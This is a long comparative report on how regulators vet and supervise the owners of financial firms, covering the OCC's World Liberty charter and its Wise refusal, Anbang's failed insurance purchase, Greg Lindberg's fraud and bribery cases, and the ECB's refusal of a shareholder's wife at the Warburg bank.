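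David Wachsman, a spokesman for World Liberty Financial, replied that none of the company's leaders or employees worked for the government and that there were no conflicts of interest, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Family Crypto Firm Is Expected to Get Federal Banking Privileges*. Even if true, this does not address Warren's objection, which was to an owner in government. The White House said there was no conflict because the president's assets were in a trust managed by his children. ABC News noted that a blind trust typically has an independent trustee.

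The OCC granted preliminary approval on 14 August. The bank must hold at least $20 million in capital, with at least $10 million in liquid assets, and retain an internal auditor. It must inform the OCC before appointing a senior executive. The OCC may still modify, suspend or rescind the approval.

In the approval letter, Stephen Lybarger, the senior deputy comptroller who had signed the Wise refusal, acknowledged concerns that Gould might go easy on World Liberty or treat its competitors unfairly, NOTUS reported. He answered that career staff had reviewed and approved the application. According to Stablecoin Insider, the OCC added that Gould and the staff had met their statutory and ethical obligations, and that federal law permitted the proposed business. It noted that Congress had recognised the power of uninsured national banks to issue stablecoins in the GENIUS Act of 2025.

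These answers cover who did the review and whether a trust bank may issue stablecoins, but not whether a president should own part of a bank that his appointees supervise. The OCC did address the owners' influence over the bank. Three indirect investors in WLTC Holdings made passivity commitments, one of which was signed by Eric Trump, the president's son, according to Ledger Insights' *OCC grants World Liberty Trust a preliminary trust charter, with notable smallprint*. The investors made the usual promises, including letting management vote any holding above 9.9%.

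The commitments may make less difference than they would for an index fund, because the managers who would cast the votes include Zachary Witkoff, whose family founded the business with the Trumps. The investors also keep their share of the profits. More importantly, the commitments limit an owner's influence over the bank, but Warren was worried about influence over the regulator.

### Why the OCC refused Wise

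Wise already moved money for American customers under licences from 48 states. It wanted to transfer most of that business to a national trust bank, which could apply for an account at the Federal Reserve and so rely less on other banks to make payments. It applied in June 2025. Less than a month later, its American subsidiary, Wise US, accepted a consent order from a group of state regulators over its anti-money-laundering controls and agreed to pay $4.2 million. The regulators had found that Wise US reported suspicious activity late, had problems with its transaction data, and failed to correct earlier deficiencies on time.

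The OCC wrote in its refusal of 21 July 2026 that enforcement actions of this kind do not automatically decide an application. But the new bank planned to rely heavily on the group's existing controls, and Wise US had failed to comply with rules less demanding than those for banks. The OCC could not conclude that the bank would obey the law until Wise had fixed the problems across the whole group.

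The OCC also found that the organisers did not know banking law well enough, partly because of their involvement in the long-standing failures at Wise US, and that they had chosen directors and managers with too little experience of money-laundering controls. Neither the organisers nor the proposed managers had shown enough experience of fiduciary work (managing assets on other people's behalf), which Wise US had never done.

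The OCC refused Wise's application on grounds of competence and the sponsor's record. It published no finding that anyone at Wise was dishonest, and its letter does not discuss the fitness of Wise's shareholders. Under the regulation, founders can replace directors, hire specialists and repair their controls, and the OCC left Wise free to apply again. Wise said it would submit a new application for a trust bank, according to Banking Dive.

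Public refusals are unusual. According to a client note from the law firm Katten, federal banking agencies typically suggest that an applicant withdraw if approval looks unlikely, which avoids the damage of a published denial. Wise's shares fell about 9% when the OCC published its decision. Katten also noted that, in the OCC's field investigation, examiners can go beyond the application and interview employees and suppliers.

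World Liberty's directors had little obvious experience of banking either. Zachary Witkoff, who graduated in 2015, had worked in property investment before co-founding the crypto company. The others were a property executive, a former chief investment officer at an insurer, a former head of an accounting firm, and the founder of a brokerage and a compliance consultancy. None of their published biographies mentions a job at a bank. The application did name a chief trust officer and a chief compliance officer.

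This does not prove that the OCC applied a lower standard to World Liberty, because the agency had confidential reports on the directors and executives. Wise US had also been moving money for years, long enough for state regulators to find violations, while World Liberty had little record of its own as an issuer because BitGo had been issuing USD1. A test based largely on past conduct can favour a newcomer over an established company whose mistakes regulators have already found.

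### Whether the OCC could judge the president's company

One reading is that the OCC kept to its statute. Under Gould, it had already given conditional approval to about a dozen crypto companies, so World Liberty received the same treatment as many others. The OCC had also just refused Wise, and Prescott Ford, a former OCC examiner, told S&P Global that the denials showed approval was "not going to be a rubber stamp". The chartering criteria do not bar politicians or their families, and since June the OCC has been unable to reject an applicant merely because the public might disapprove of its owners.

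There is also a case for regulators ignoring politics. If the OCC could reject a bank because a president's family owned part of it, a later comptroller might use the same power to reject a bank owned by the president's opponents. On this view, Congress should decide whether presidents may own banks. Warren herself complained that Congress had failed to deal with these conflicts of interest when it passed the GENIUS Act.

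On the other reading, no OCC official was in a position to judge this owner. Career staff may have reviewed the application conscientiously, but they work for Gould, and the president can remove him. Staff could anticipate that a refusal might harm them, even if nobody gave an improper order. The problem would continue after approval, since the same agency would examine the bank and decide whether to punish it. Joseph Lynyak, a banking lawyer, called the conflict "highly suspicious" in American Banker's *Conflict of interest concerns cloud Trump firm's banking bid*.

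The approval does not establish whether the review was impartial or biased, because either kind could have ended in approval. The Wise refusal is limited evidence of impartiality, because Wise had a public record of violations and no comparable influence over the regulator. The approval of other crypto companies is somewhat better evidence, although critics reply that the administration's general friendliness to crypto also benefits the president's family. Fortune (2026) noted that Todd Phillips, a banking law professor, had warned in August 2025 that the family's stablecoin business and the OCC's growing role in crypto created a potential for conflicts.

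Publishing the ownership chart would have let outsiders check part of the review without changing who made the decision. Warren's proposal that Trump sell his stake would have removed the conflict, but the chartering criteria do not require a sale. World Liberty could also have sought a charter from a state regulator, which would not answer to the president. It would then have lost one of the main advantages of a national charter, the ability to override some state regulation. The state regulator would also have had to act alone in refusing or disciplining a sitting president's business.

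## Insurance owners in the United States: Anbang and Greg Lindberg

States are the main regulators of American insurers, and anyone who wants control of an insurer needs approval from the insurance commissioner in its home state. Anbang, a Chinese insurance group, spent 17 months trying to buy a life insurer based in Iowa but never got approval because it did not adequately explain who was behind its shareholders. Greg Lindberg, a North Carolina investor, did gain control of several insurers. He then steered more than $2 billion from them into his other companies and tried to bribe the commissioner who supervised the insurers.

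### How a state reviews a buyer

The commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model laws for the states to adopt. Its model law on ownership is the *Insurance Holding Company System Regulatory Act* (2021), known as Model 440. Every state has adopted it in some form, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, though the wording and interpretation vary.

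Under the model act, commissioners presume that anyone with 10% or more of an insurer's votes controls it. A shareholder can rebut the presumption by filing a disclaimer disclosing all their material ties to the insurer. The disclaimer takes effect unless the commissioner rejects it within 30 days. A commissioner can also find control below 10%, after a hearing. New York's regulator may do so based on board seats, governance rights or investment contracts, according to a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

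Suppose Anna Keller wants to buy 12% of a life insurer based in Iowa and have a say in how it is run. Before buying, she must file a sworn statement, called a Form A, with the Iowa insurance commissioner and send the insurer a copy. She must list every post she has held in the past five years and any conviction in the past ten, apart from minor traffic offences. If she buys through a company, it must supply the same details for each of its directors and executive officers, including people it has chosen but not yet appointed. The commissioner can also require these details for anyone who owns more than 10% of that company.

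Keller must also say where the money comes from and describe every arrangement that concerns the shares, including loans, options, loss guarantees and voting agreements. BCCI's nominees held First American under hidden arrangements of this kind. She must also submit five years of audited accounts and any plans to sell the insurer's assets or change its business or management. If any of her answers changes materially, she must report it within two business days.

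The commissioner must approve the purchase unless, after a public hearing, he or she finds one of six grounds for refusal:

- the insurer would no longer qualify for its licence;
- the purchase would substantially reduce competition;
- the buyer's finances might endanger the insurer or its policyholders;
- the buyer's plans for the insurer are unfair to policyholders and against the public interest;
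- the "competence, experience and integrity" of the people who would run the insurer make the purchase contrary to the interests of policyholders and the public;
- the purchase is likely to harm the insurance-buying public.

At the hearing, the buyer, the insurer and anyone else whose interests are affected may present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, so the commissioner needs findings that can survive a challenge. Unlike a bank's buyer, an insurer's buyer gains nothing if the regulator misses the deadline, because it cannot complete the purchase until the commissioner approves. A buyer kept waiting too long can ask a court to order a decision, but that means suing the regulator whose approval it needs.

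Most filings do not raise this difficulty. When one small life insurer applied to buy another in 2020, the notice from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance (2020) named C. Brent Haggard as the person at the top of the buyer's ownership chain.

### Anbang and its 39 shareholders

In November 2015, Anbang agreed to pay about $1.6 billion for Fidelity & Guaranty Life, a life insurance and annuity company in Des Moines. Anbang needed approval from regulators in Iowa and in New York, where Fidelity & Guaranty also did business. The federal committee that reviews foreign investment for national security risks cleared the purchase in March 2016, but the state regulators were concerned about who owned Anbang.

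Anbang started in 2004 with seven shareholders and 500 million yuan of capital, according to Caixin Global's *Anbang Likely to Drop $1.6 Billion Fidelity & Guaranty Life Purchase* (2017). By 2015 it had 39 shareholders and 61.9 billion yuan. Most shareholders held 2% or 3%, so few appeared to be near the 10% line. But Caixin's reporters found in 2015 that many of them had links to Anbang's chairman, Wu Xiaohui. If Wu had controlled just four holders of 3% each, he would have had 12%, because the model act treats people acting in concert as one person.

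A list of names and percentages could not show how Anbang's shareholders were related to one another or where the money for the purchase would come from, so New York's Department of Financial Services asked about both, according to a Dow Jones report summarised by Insurance Business. People familiar with the matter also said the department had doubts about how Anbang would fund the reserves of the American insurer it wanted to buy, ThinkAdvisor (2016) reported.

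Anbang's answers did not satisfy the department. A person close to the deal told Caixin that the department had also asked China's insurance regulator about Anbang but had not received the information it wanted. Anbang withdrew its New York application in May 2016, saying it would file again soon, and kept its Iowa application open. The parties postponed completion three times. Fidelity & Guaranty Life offered a further extension if Anbang could secure a hearing in Iowa by 17 April 2017, but Iowa did not announce one, and Fidelity & Guaranty Life ended the agreement that month.

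Neither state had held a hearing or found against Anbang on any of the six grounds. Anbang had to document its ownership, and until it did, the regulators could leave the application undecided without proving that Wu secretly controlled anything. This spared them from making a contested finding about a foreign company whose records they could not inspect. It also puts honest buyers at risk, because a regulator who dislikes an applicant could keep asking questions until the contract expires, without ever having to give reasons that a court could review.

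Keyvan and Oguss (2017) note in *China-Outbound/US-Inbound M&A* that two other Chinese groups, Fosun and China Minsheng, had bought American insurers through the same process. This is some evidence that the regulators were not simply avoiding a Chinese owner. The two lawyers advised later buyers to answer questions openly and suggested arranging the ownership so that people with no say in running the insurer are left out of the review. Such an arrangement is sensible for a truly passive investor, but it gives a hidden controller a reason to look passive.

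Later in 2017, a company called CF Corp bought Fidelity & Guaranty Life instead. According to the Iowa Insurance Division's order, CF Corp's witness at the Iowa hearing could identify its future owners as public shareholders, entities controlled by the investment firm Blackstone, and the largest title insurer in the country.

Chinese regulators took over Anbang in February 2018, and in May a Shanghai court sentenced Wu to 18 years in prison for fraud and embezzlement. The American regulators had kept Anbang out without needing to foresee any of this, because a question about its ownership remained unanswered.

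### Lindberg and the 40% agreement

Lindberg founded the investment company Eli Global and owned Global Bankers Insurance Group. According to Sellers (*Court blocks Lindberg's bid to ease grip on $1.2B insurer empire*), he bought four insurers in 2014 and moved their legal home to North Carolina, which made that state their main regulator. One of them, Southland National, sold policies that pay for funerals.

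Before the move, Lindberg agreed with Wayne Goodwin, then North Carolina's insurance commissioner, that the insurers could invest up to 40% of their assets in affiliated companies. Goodwin's successor later told reporters that the usual industry guideline was 10%, according to InsuranceNewsNet. North Carolina had no statutory cap before 2019, although its insurance department could set a limit.

The size of the cap matters because an insurer may be unable to sell a stake in its owner's private company when claims fall due. Suppose an insurer has $1 billion of assets and owes its policyholders $920 million, leaving a surplus of $80 million. If it has put $400 million into the owner's companies and those investments lose a quarter of their value, the $100 million loss leaves the insurer $20 million short of what it owes. If such investments were capped at 10% of assets, the same percentage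 fall would cost at most $25 million, and the insurer could still pay everyone.

Lindberg used the allowance to put about $1.2 billion of the four insurers' money into other businesses he owned or controlled. The total across his whole insurance group was higher. Mark Maremont of the *Wall Street Journal* told the radio station WFAE that Lindberg's life insurers had lent at least $2 billion to help buy nearly 100 companies in a range of industries. Over five years, Eli Global's revenue grew as much as twentyfold, to about $3 billion.

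Jackie Obusek, a long-serving official at the insurance department, was worried about the insurers' affiliated investments as early as March 2015. Lindberg's representatives responded to criticism of these investments in 2019 by arguing that the department had known what he was doing. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Billionaire Insurance Company Owner Greg Lindberg's Camp Refutes WSJ Reporting*, they said the department had approved a restructuring in 2015 that moved some loans into separate companies under an outside manager, so that the loans no longer counted as affiliated. They also said the insurers had sent the department monthly reports on all their assets since July 2017.

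Although the department had agreed to a great deal, Lindberg later pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that involved deceiving it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner of Multinational Investment Company Sentenced in $2B Fraud* describes how he and others circulated insurers' money among his companies and misled regulators about the transactions. He also "forgave" more than $125 million in loans from the insurers to himself, and spent the proceeds of the fraud on private jets, mansions and a yacht.

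### The bribery case

Mike Causey defeated Goodwin, whom Lindberg had publicly supported, in the November 2016 election for commissioner. Causey cut the cap on affiliated investments from 40% to 10% and promoted Obusek to senior deputy commissioner, which gave her responsibility for reviewing Lindberg's insurers.

According to an appeal judgment in *United States v. Lindberg*, published by FindLaw, Causey learned just before his first meeting with Lindberg that Lindberg had given Causey's campaign $10,000. He thought the size and timing were unusual and decided to return the money. At the meeting, Lindberg's consultant John Gray explained that Eli Global was buying an insurer in Michigan and asked Causey to put in a good word with the commissioner there. Causey did so while his own department had doubts about Lindberg's existing insurers.

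Causey then turned down $110,000 that Lindberg had routed to his campaign through the state Republican Party, and went to the FBI. He recorded his calls and meetings with Lindberg's circle for several months in 2018. Lindberg and Gray first wanted him to hire an Eli Global vice-president to oversee Lindberg's insurers. When Causey worried about how that would look, Lindberg asked him to replace Obusek with another department employee. The men discussed between $500,000 and $2 million in support for Causey's re-election. Causey pretended to accept the offer on 25 July 2018, and his campaign received a total of $250,000 through the party.

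A jury convicted Lindberg in March 2020, and the judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit overturned the verdict in June 2022. One of the two charges required the jury to find that Lindberg had sought an "official act" in return for the money. The trial judge had told jurors that replacing a senior deputy commissioner was such an act, instead of letting them decide, and the appeals court concluded that this error affected both counts. Lindberg had by then served nearly two years, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Mogul Lindberg Gets 12 Years for $2 Billion Fraud* (2026).

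A second jury convicted Lindberg of the bribery charges in May 2024. Prosecutors had separately charged him in February 2023 with 13 counts over the insurers' money, including false statements to regulators, and he pleaded guilty to two conspiracy counts in November 2024. On 26 May 2026, a judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison for both cases combined. Christopher Herwig, his chief investment officer, cooperated with prosecutors and received a two-year sentence in August.

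### What policyholders lost

The four insurers had about 262,000 policyholders, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NC judge puts Greg Lindberg insurance companies into liquidation*. In June 2019 a court put them into rehabilitation, a form of receivership in which the regulator runs a company and tries to repair it. For years, holders of annuities, which many people buy as retirement savings, could get their money only through approved hardship withdrawals and a single payment of $10,000. InsuranceNewsNet's *Policyholders wait as Greg Lindberg insurers remain stuck in receivership* describes an 80-year-old woman with a history of cancer who had $250,000 locked in one contract.

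State guaranty associations, which cover policies when an insurer fails, generally pay up to $300,000 per policyholder, but only after a court orders liquidation. A court ordered Southland National's liquidation in May 2023, while the other insurers stayed in rehabilitation longer. Regulators eventually released more than $1.2 billion to annuity holders in partial withdrawals. In 2026, a Texas company, Continental General, took over about 91,000 policies from Colorado Bankers Life and Bankers Life, and then 60,000 from Southland National, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

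When Lindberg was sentenced, policyholders and other victims were still owed more than $1 billion, according to the Justice Department. Two days later, the judge ordered him to pay more than $1.6 billion in restitution. A court-appointed special master had estimated his assets at between $1.2 billion and $1.9 billion, so they may not cover the full amount. Lindberg's lawyers argued that he was entitled to nearly $2.9 billion in credits and had already overpaid. On 14 August the Fourth Circuit refused to suspend the order while he appeals (Hilton, 2026, *Court losses bring Greg Lindberg fraud victims closer to restitution*). In February, a judge in a separate civil case had ordered him to pay $526 million.

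### Screening at entry and supervising an owner afterwards

Anbang could not satisfy regulators about who owned it at the time, whereas the harm Lindberg did came after he bought his insurers in 2014. Prosecutors said his fraud began no later than 2016, two years after the purchases, and no check of his convictions or past employment in 2014 could have found it.

Herwig's lawyer told the sentencing judge that all had seemed well until 2016, when Lindberg changed how he invested (Rabb, 2026, *Lindberg's Right-Hand Man Sentenced to Two Years After Cooperating With Prosecutors*). Herwig had an obvious interest in that version, because it shortened the period in which he should have noticed something. But the 40% agreement came before the insurers moved to North Carolina, and Obusek was already concerned in early 2015. Lindberg may have become dishonest only later, but his plan to finance his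 own businesses with policyholders' money was visible almost from the start.

A review at entry could have dealt with that plan even if Lindberg's record was clean. Keyvan and Oguss note that commissioners often negotiate conditions with a buyer, such as closer scrutiny of transactions with affiliates, restrictions on dividends, or a promise to hold extra capital in the insurer. North Carolina could have insisted on a low cap before the insurers moved there, but it agreed to a cap four times the usual guideline.

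After approval, a commissioner's main protection is control over transactions between an insurer and its owner's other companies. The model act requires a life insurer to give 30 days' notice before lending or investing 3% or more of its assets within the group, and the commissioner can forbid the transaction. For the insurer with $1,000 million in assets, the threshold is $30 million. Insurers may not avoid the rule by splitting a large loan into small ones, or by lending to an outsider who has agreed to pass the money on to an affiliate. These rules apply whatever the owner's character, an approach consistent with Maurer and Haber's history of Mexican banking. But they depend on honest reporting, which Lindberg's circular transactions were meant to defeat.

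Regulators can check what an insurer reports by examining it. Under the model act, a commissioner can inspect the books of an insurer and its affiliates, hire outside experts at the insurer's expense, and question witnesses under oath if the insurer does not comply. Causey said his officials began to question the finances of Lindberg's companies after a routine examination in 2017. By then, much of the money was in businesses that the insurers could not quickly sell.

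The act's power to block an owner from voting would have been little help, because it covers shares acquired in breach of the act, not those of an approved owner who later misbehaves. A commissioner can still void improper contracts, suspend the insurer's licence or seek receivership. If an insurer fails, its receiver can recover dividends and bonuses paid in the previous year, but Lindberg had taken most of the money out as loans and investments.

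When Lindberg agreed to the insurers' rehabilitation in June 2019, he also promised to put the companies that had borrowed from them under a new holding company with an independent board. He missed the September deadline, and the insurers sued. A court froze the companies' assets in October 2019 and, after a trial in 2021, ordered him to keep his promise. In 2024 it appointed a receiver for his main holding company. The receiver soon reported a $633 million transfer of shares and more than $500,000 of Lindberg's personal expenses as possible breaches of the freeze. According to Sellers, a further appeal ruling in December 2025 kept the restrictions in force, more than six years after the seizure.

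Supervision after entry also depends on particular officials staying in their posts and doing their jobs for as long as the owner holds the firm, a weakness Lindberg understood. In those recorded meetings, he mainly asked Causey to replace the person applying the law and the cap, rather than to change either. If Causey had accepted, an official of Lindberg's choosing could have been in charge of enforcing the model act against him, with every rule unchanged.

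## The European Central Bank's refusal at the Warburg bank

Greg Lindberg's regulators had few good options once they had let him in. German supervisors faced a milder version of this problem at M.M. Warburg & Co, a private bank in Hamburg. They considered one of its main owners unsuitable, and he had agreed to let other people vote his shares. He then tried to transfer the decisive share to his wife. In May 2023 the European Central Bank refused to let her have it. It did not accuse her of misconduct, but it expected her husband to keep influencing the bank through her and thought she knew too little about banking to control one. She challenged the refusal before the General Court, the EU's lower court, and lost. The court's judgment, *YH v European Central Bank* (2025), is the main source for what happened and calls her YH to withhold her name.

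### Five criteria and 60 working days

The rules for banks are in the Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, which each EU country writes into its own law. Anyone who wants a qualifying holding, usually 10% or more of a bank, must notify the national supervisor in writing before buying. Germany's supervisor is the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority (BaFin).

Under the rules that applied in 2023, the supervisor had two working days to acknowledge a notice and 60 working days, about twelve weeks, to assess it. It could pause the assessment once, usually for up to 20 working days, to ask for more information. If the supervisor did not oppose the purchase in writing before the period ended, the purchase was deemed approved, much as under the Change in Bank Control Act in the United States.

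In the euro area, the ECB makes the final decision. The national supervisor collects and examines the documents and proposes a decision, which the ECB can reject. This applies even to small banks that the ECB does not supervise directly, which is why the Warburg case came before it.

The ECB judges a purchase against five criteria in Article 23 of the directive:

- the buyer's reputation;
- the reputation, knowledge, skills and experience of anyone who will direct the bank as a result of the purchase;
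- the buyer's financial soundness, given the kind of business the bank does;
- whether the bank will still be able to meet its prudential requirements, and whether its new group has a structure that supervisors can see into;
- whether there are reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing.

The ECB can refuse a buyer for failing a single criterion if it has reasonable grounds, or because the buyer's information is incomplete. Unlike the American banking statute, the criteria don't cover monopoly or competition, which the EU leaves to competition authorities. EU countries may not add stricter requirements.

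Solvency II, the EU's 2009 insurance directive, sets the same 10% threshold, the same 60 working days and essentially the same five criteria for insurers. The similarity is deliberate, because in 2007 the EU rewrote the ownership rules for banks, insurers and investment firms in a single directive. The main difference is that the national insurance supervisor makes the final decision, since the ECB does not supervise insurers.

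None of these laws defines reputation. In 2016 the European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets issued joint guidelines that divide a buyer's reputation into integrity and professional competence. A buyer with integrity has no "negative records", such as convictions, prosecutions or enforcement action by a regulator. But under the guidelines, a clean criminal record is not sufficient proof of integrity, especially while allegations persist. Supervisors may also consider the reputation of anyone with a close family or business relationship to the buyer.

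The guidelines divide competence into experience of managing shareholdings and experience of the financial business concerned. Supervisors should ask for more competence from a buyer who will have more influence. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities must say whether they intend to comply and, if not, explain why. BaFin and the ECB both undertook to follow them. The ECB's 2023 guide to qualifying holdings takes the same approach.

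### How 0.01% became 100%

In 2013 YH's husband, whose family owned part of the Warburg bank, wanted to pass his stake in a family holding company to his children. He transferred 87.5% of the holding company's capital to another company set up for their benefit, but kept the right to the income from those shares for life. He also kept a "golden share", which carried 51% of the holding company's votes whatever its share of the capital.

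His plan was then to give the golden share to his wife, which would have divided the holding company like this:

| Shareholder | Capital | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| YH | 0.01% | 51% |
| Her husband | 12.49% | 6% |
| The children's company | 87.5% | 43% |

The holding company owned 40.24% of Warburg Gruppe, the group's parent company. Another large shareholder owned 41.25%, and seven small shareholders, some of them relatives of the husband, owned the rest. Warburg Gruppe owned all of the bank. The bank owned all of a second private bank, Marcard, Stein & Co, and 60% of a mortgage bank, so the purchase involved three banks.

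YH's economic interest in the bank would have been about 0.004% (0.01% of 40.24% of 100%, multiplying down the ownership chain), or roughly €4,000 of every €100 million the bank was worth. But with 51% of the votes in the holding company, she alone could decide how it voted its whole 40.24% of the group.

That still left her short of a majority, and the largest shareholder was somebody else. Her lawyers argued that she would therefore acquire no qualifying holding in the bank, because the holding company did not control the group. The ECB answered that all the shareholders of Warburg Gruppe were acting in concert. Regulators credit each shareholder acting in concert with the combined holdings of them all, so on this view YH would acquire 100% of the votes in the bank.

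The ECB had no written agreement to vote together at the level of Warburg Gruppe. It pieced the concert together from several indications that the joint guidelines list:

- Shareholders could not sell to anyone outside the owning families without the consent of the general meeting.
- YH's husband and another man, whom the judges call A, had both been managing directors of the family holding company and of its largest co-shareholder. The two men and the two companies also had the same legal representatives.
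- The shareholders had once agreed to pay for the mortgage bank out of a special distribution of Warburg Gruppe's retained profits.
- BaFin found no past resolution on which they had voted differently. They had passed complicated resolutions unanimously, in a very short time and without much discussion.

YH disputed each of these points. She said that the relatives among the shareholders were distant, that she had no contact with them, and that they owned only 0.58%. She argued that the guidelines' reference to a shared source of finance must mean outside money, because shareholders in any company receive dividends from the same source. She also said that she had taken no part in the earlier votes and could not be expected to prove that no concert existed.

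The General Court rejected all these arguments. It found that the guidelines do not distinguish between outside and inside money, and that YH had neither produced an example of shareholders voting without coordination nor explained why she could not find one. Because the ECB has broad discretion over bank supervision, the judges generally ask whether it got the facts wrong, misread the law or made a manifest error. The buyer must bring enough evidence to make the ECB's assessment implausible.

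Each indication on its own would fit an ordinary family business whose owners get on well. Together they make concerted action likely, and the voting record is the strongest indication. But the choice of 100% over something lower mattered, because a person who acquires control of a bank needs more competence than one who acquires a large minority stake, and the ECB used the higher standard against her.

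### Eighteen months from notice to refusal

The husband had trouble with his regulator before the transfer began. Between 2007 and 2011, when he was a managing director, the Warburg bank took part in "cum/ex" trades, in which traders passed shares around quickly near the day of a dividend so that more than one party could claim a refund of a tax paid only once. German prosecutors investigated him for tax evasion. In 2019 BaFin concluded that he and A were of bad repute, and prepared to remove them from the bank's supervisory board and suspend their votes. They resigned and appointed two proxies to vote in their place, and BaFin dropped the measures. When YH filed her notice, the proxies had been voting since February 2020.

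She sent the notice to BaFin on 12 November 2021. BaFin took nine months to respond, partly because the notice mentioned a planned merger of Warburg Gruppe with the bank, and officials thought it was part of that project. In September 2022 they asked for more information and for separate notices covering the other two banks. She sent the last of these in January 2023. BaFin then asked about the price of the shares, her tax returns and her sources of income.

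The 60 working days began only on 8 February 2023, when the file was complete. On 3 April YH and her lawyer met ECB officials, including the chair of its Supervisory Board. The next day BaFin proposed that the ECB allow the transfer. On 5 April YH offered to vote jointly with one of the two proxies for a year. A week later the ECB sent her a draft refusal, and she commented on it on 21 April. The ECB emailed her the refusal on 5 May, the last of the 60 working days.

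The refusal came almost 18 months after YH's notice. Anbang had waited slightly less time for a decision on its Iowa insurer and never got one, whereas YH received a decision with reasons, which she could challenge in court. But the deadline covered only the last three months of her wait. The court agreed that BaFin had caused delays, and held that they had not changed the content of the refusal or the length of the assessment.

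The closest argument in the case was about the deadline. YH had emailed her final answers on 1 February and posted the originals, which reached BaFin on 3 February. If the deadline had been counted from the email, it would probably have passed before 5 May, and the law would have treated her as approved. The court sided with BaFin, because she had not used either of the two email addresses BaFin had set aside for such documents and had herself described the email as an advance copy. The ECB's emailed refusal was valid because different rules govern how the ECB notifies people.

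### What worried the ECB

The ECB gave three grounds for its refusal: YH did not meet the reputation standard, she was not financially sound enough to give the bank more capital if needed, and the transfer would not allow effective supervision. The court examined only reputation, because one ground is enough to justify a refusal.

Part of that ground concerned YH's competence. She had a doctorate in business administration and 13 years' experience in property, but had never worked in banking. She had stopped paid work in 2006 for family reasons and had volunteered for charities since 2014. The ECB expected her, as a controlling shareholder, to know her rights and duties under company and banking law, though not to have a bank director's skills. She argued that she could rely on the bank's boards and on outside advisers. The court found no manifest error in the ECB's view.

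The other part was integrity, and here the ECB's concern was her husband. It had "very serious doubts" about his reputation and gave several reasons for thinking that he would influence the bank through her:

- She would own 0.01% of the capital, so almost none of the profits would be hers. He would receive them, through his own shares and his right to the income from the children's.
- She had no regular income, and much of her wealth came from an investment financed by a company that he managed. If the bank needed capital, she would probably have to ask him for it.
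- She would join an agreement under which he, she and the children's company voted the same way.
- She had no banking experience of her own to set against his advice, and she had said that she would ask for it.

BaFin agreed with the ECB about the husband, and its April 2023 proposal still assumed that he was of bad repute. The two authorities disagreed about the proxies. BaFin wanted to keep them in place after the transfer and thought they were a sufficient safeguard. The ECB pointed out that the proxies held their role only by contract, while the family holding company still owned the shares. The husband had made one of them the holding company's sole managing director, and that proxy reported only to him. YH also intended to take over her husband's whole stake eventually, and nobody could guarantee that the proxies would stay after that.

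The ECB had the stronger argument, largely because BaFin had found in its annual review of the bank for 2021 that the indirect owners were unsuitable and were still exerting influence despite the proxies. In that review, it also gave the bank the lowest possible score. YH replied that the 2022 review did not show her husband influencing the proxies or breaking his promise not to instruct them. The court would not consider the 2022 review because BaFin adopted it only after the refusal.

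### A test of future conduct

Most of the items regulators examine concern the past. YH argued that the integrity test should concern her own past conduct, which contained nothing to hold against her. The ECB disagreed, writing that assessing a buyer before the purchase "necessarily requires a prediction" of how the buyer will behave, and that the facts need only point to an abstract risk, which it defined as the likelihood of an intended breach.

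The General Court accepted this. It held that assessments under Article 23 are forward-looking because their purpose is to prevent threats to banks. The ECB therefore had to show facts from which a reasonable official could expect YH's husband to tell her how to vote, but not that he had already done so or that she had done anything wrong. The court also dismissed her argument that the ECB should have approved the transfer and imposed safeguards later if problems appeared, because that would have defeated the purpose of a preventive check.

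A regulator that can act only on proven misconduct will miss someone like Lindberg, though a forecast based on his investment plans would have been fairly accurate. The ECB made a similar forecast from the ownership structure at Warburg. But nobody can check a forecast that leads to a refusal. Because the buyer never gets the share, the ECB will not find out whether she would have voted independently, and it can keep refusing similar buyers without learning how often it is wrong.

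The buyer bears almost all the harm of a mistaken refusal. A supervisor who wrongly approves an owner may have to answer for a failed bank, while one who wrongly refuses faces at worst an annulment two or three years later. The standard of review also favours the supervisor. YH waited two and a half years for a judgment. Officials therefore have a reason to refuse in doubtful cases, and the requirement of reasonable grounds is the main restraint on them.

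### Guilt by association

YH's most serious complaint was that the ECB had held her marriage against her. She argued that a family tie to a man of disputed reputation could not justify a measure against her personally, and that a wife who consults her husband can still make up her own mind. She invoked the rights to marry and to family life in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The court replied that the guidelines expressly mention close family relationships and that the ECB had relied on more than the marriage. There was specific evidence that YH's husband would be the real decision-maker whoever held the share. That concern is separate from the claim that marrying him made YH less honest, which the evidence did not support. Whoever gets the profits and supplies the capital has a strong motive to direct the votes.

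Suppose Anna Keller wants to buy 12% of a listed bank, and her husband lost his seat on a bank's supervisory board over cum/ex trades. She is using money she earned, he owns no shares, and they have no voting agreement. Apart from the marriage, nearly every fact that counted against YH is missing. The ECB could still consider her husband's record and would probably ask more questions, but the judgment gives it little support for refusing her on that ground alone.

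The ECB blurred this distinction. It wrote that a buyer who allows an unsuitable person to exercise influence can be taken to be unwilling or unable to ensure that the bank is well run. This treats the husband's expected behaviour as a flaw in his wife's reputation. Under the fourth criterion, on effective supervision, the ECB could have said simply that he would keep control, which would also have been less insulting to her.

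YH's candour did her some harm. In a September 2022 letter, she wrote that she would not refrain from asking her husband for advice, just as she would listen to other people, and that she was regularly in touch with the proxies. The ECB cited her willingness to take his advice as a reason for refusal, and the court cited the letter when it rejected her claim that she would not coordinate with other shareholders. A promise never to discuss the bank with her husband would have been less believable, and no supervisor could have checked it, but it would have left no such admission to cite.

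Another difficulty is that no court tested the case against the husband. He had no conviction after seven years of investigation. YH said that a Bonn court had found, in a December 2022 judgment, too little evidence that he had deliberately taken part in tax evasion. The ECB answered that the Bonn trial concerned another person and that the investigation of her husband was still open. BaFin never imposed its 2019 measures because he gave way first, so he had no order to challenge. When YH relied on the presumption of innocence, the General Court held that this right belonged to him and that he was not a party. It reached the same conclusion about the family's right to keep its property. It added that the ECB had not called him guilty of any crime, and that a supervisor's judgement of reputation differs in nature from a criminal verdict.

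This follows the usual legal rule that people may normally invoke only their own rights. But a finding about one person decided the outcome for another, and neither could fully contest it. The husband could have had his case heard in court by refusing BaFin's compromise in 2019, though he might have lost his voting rights permanently.

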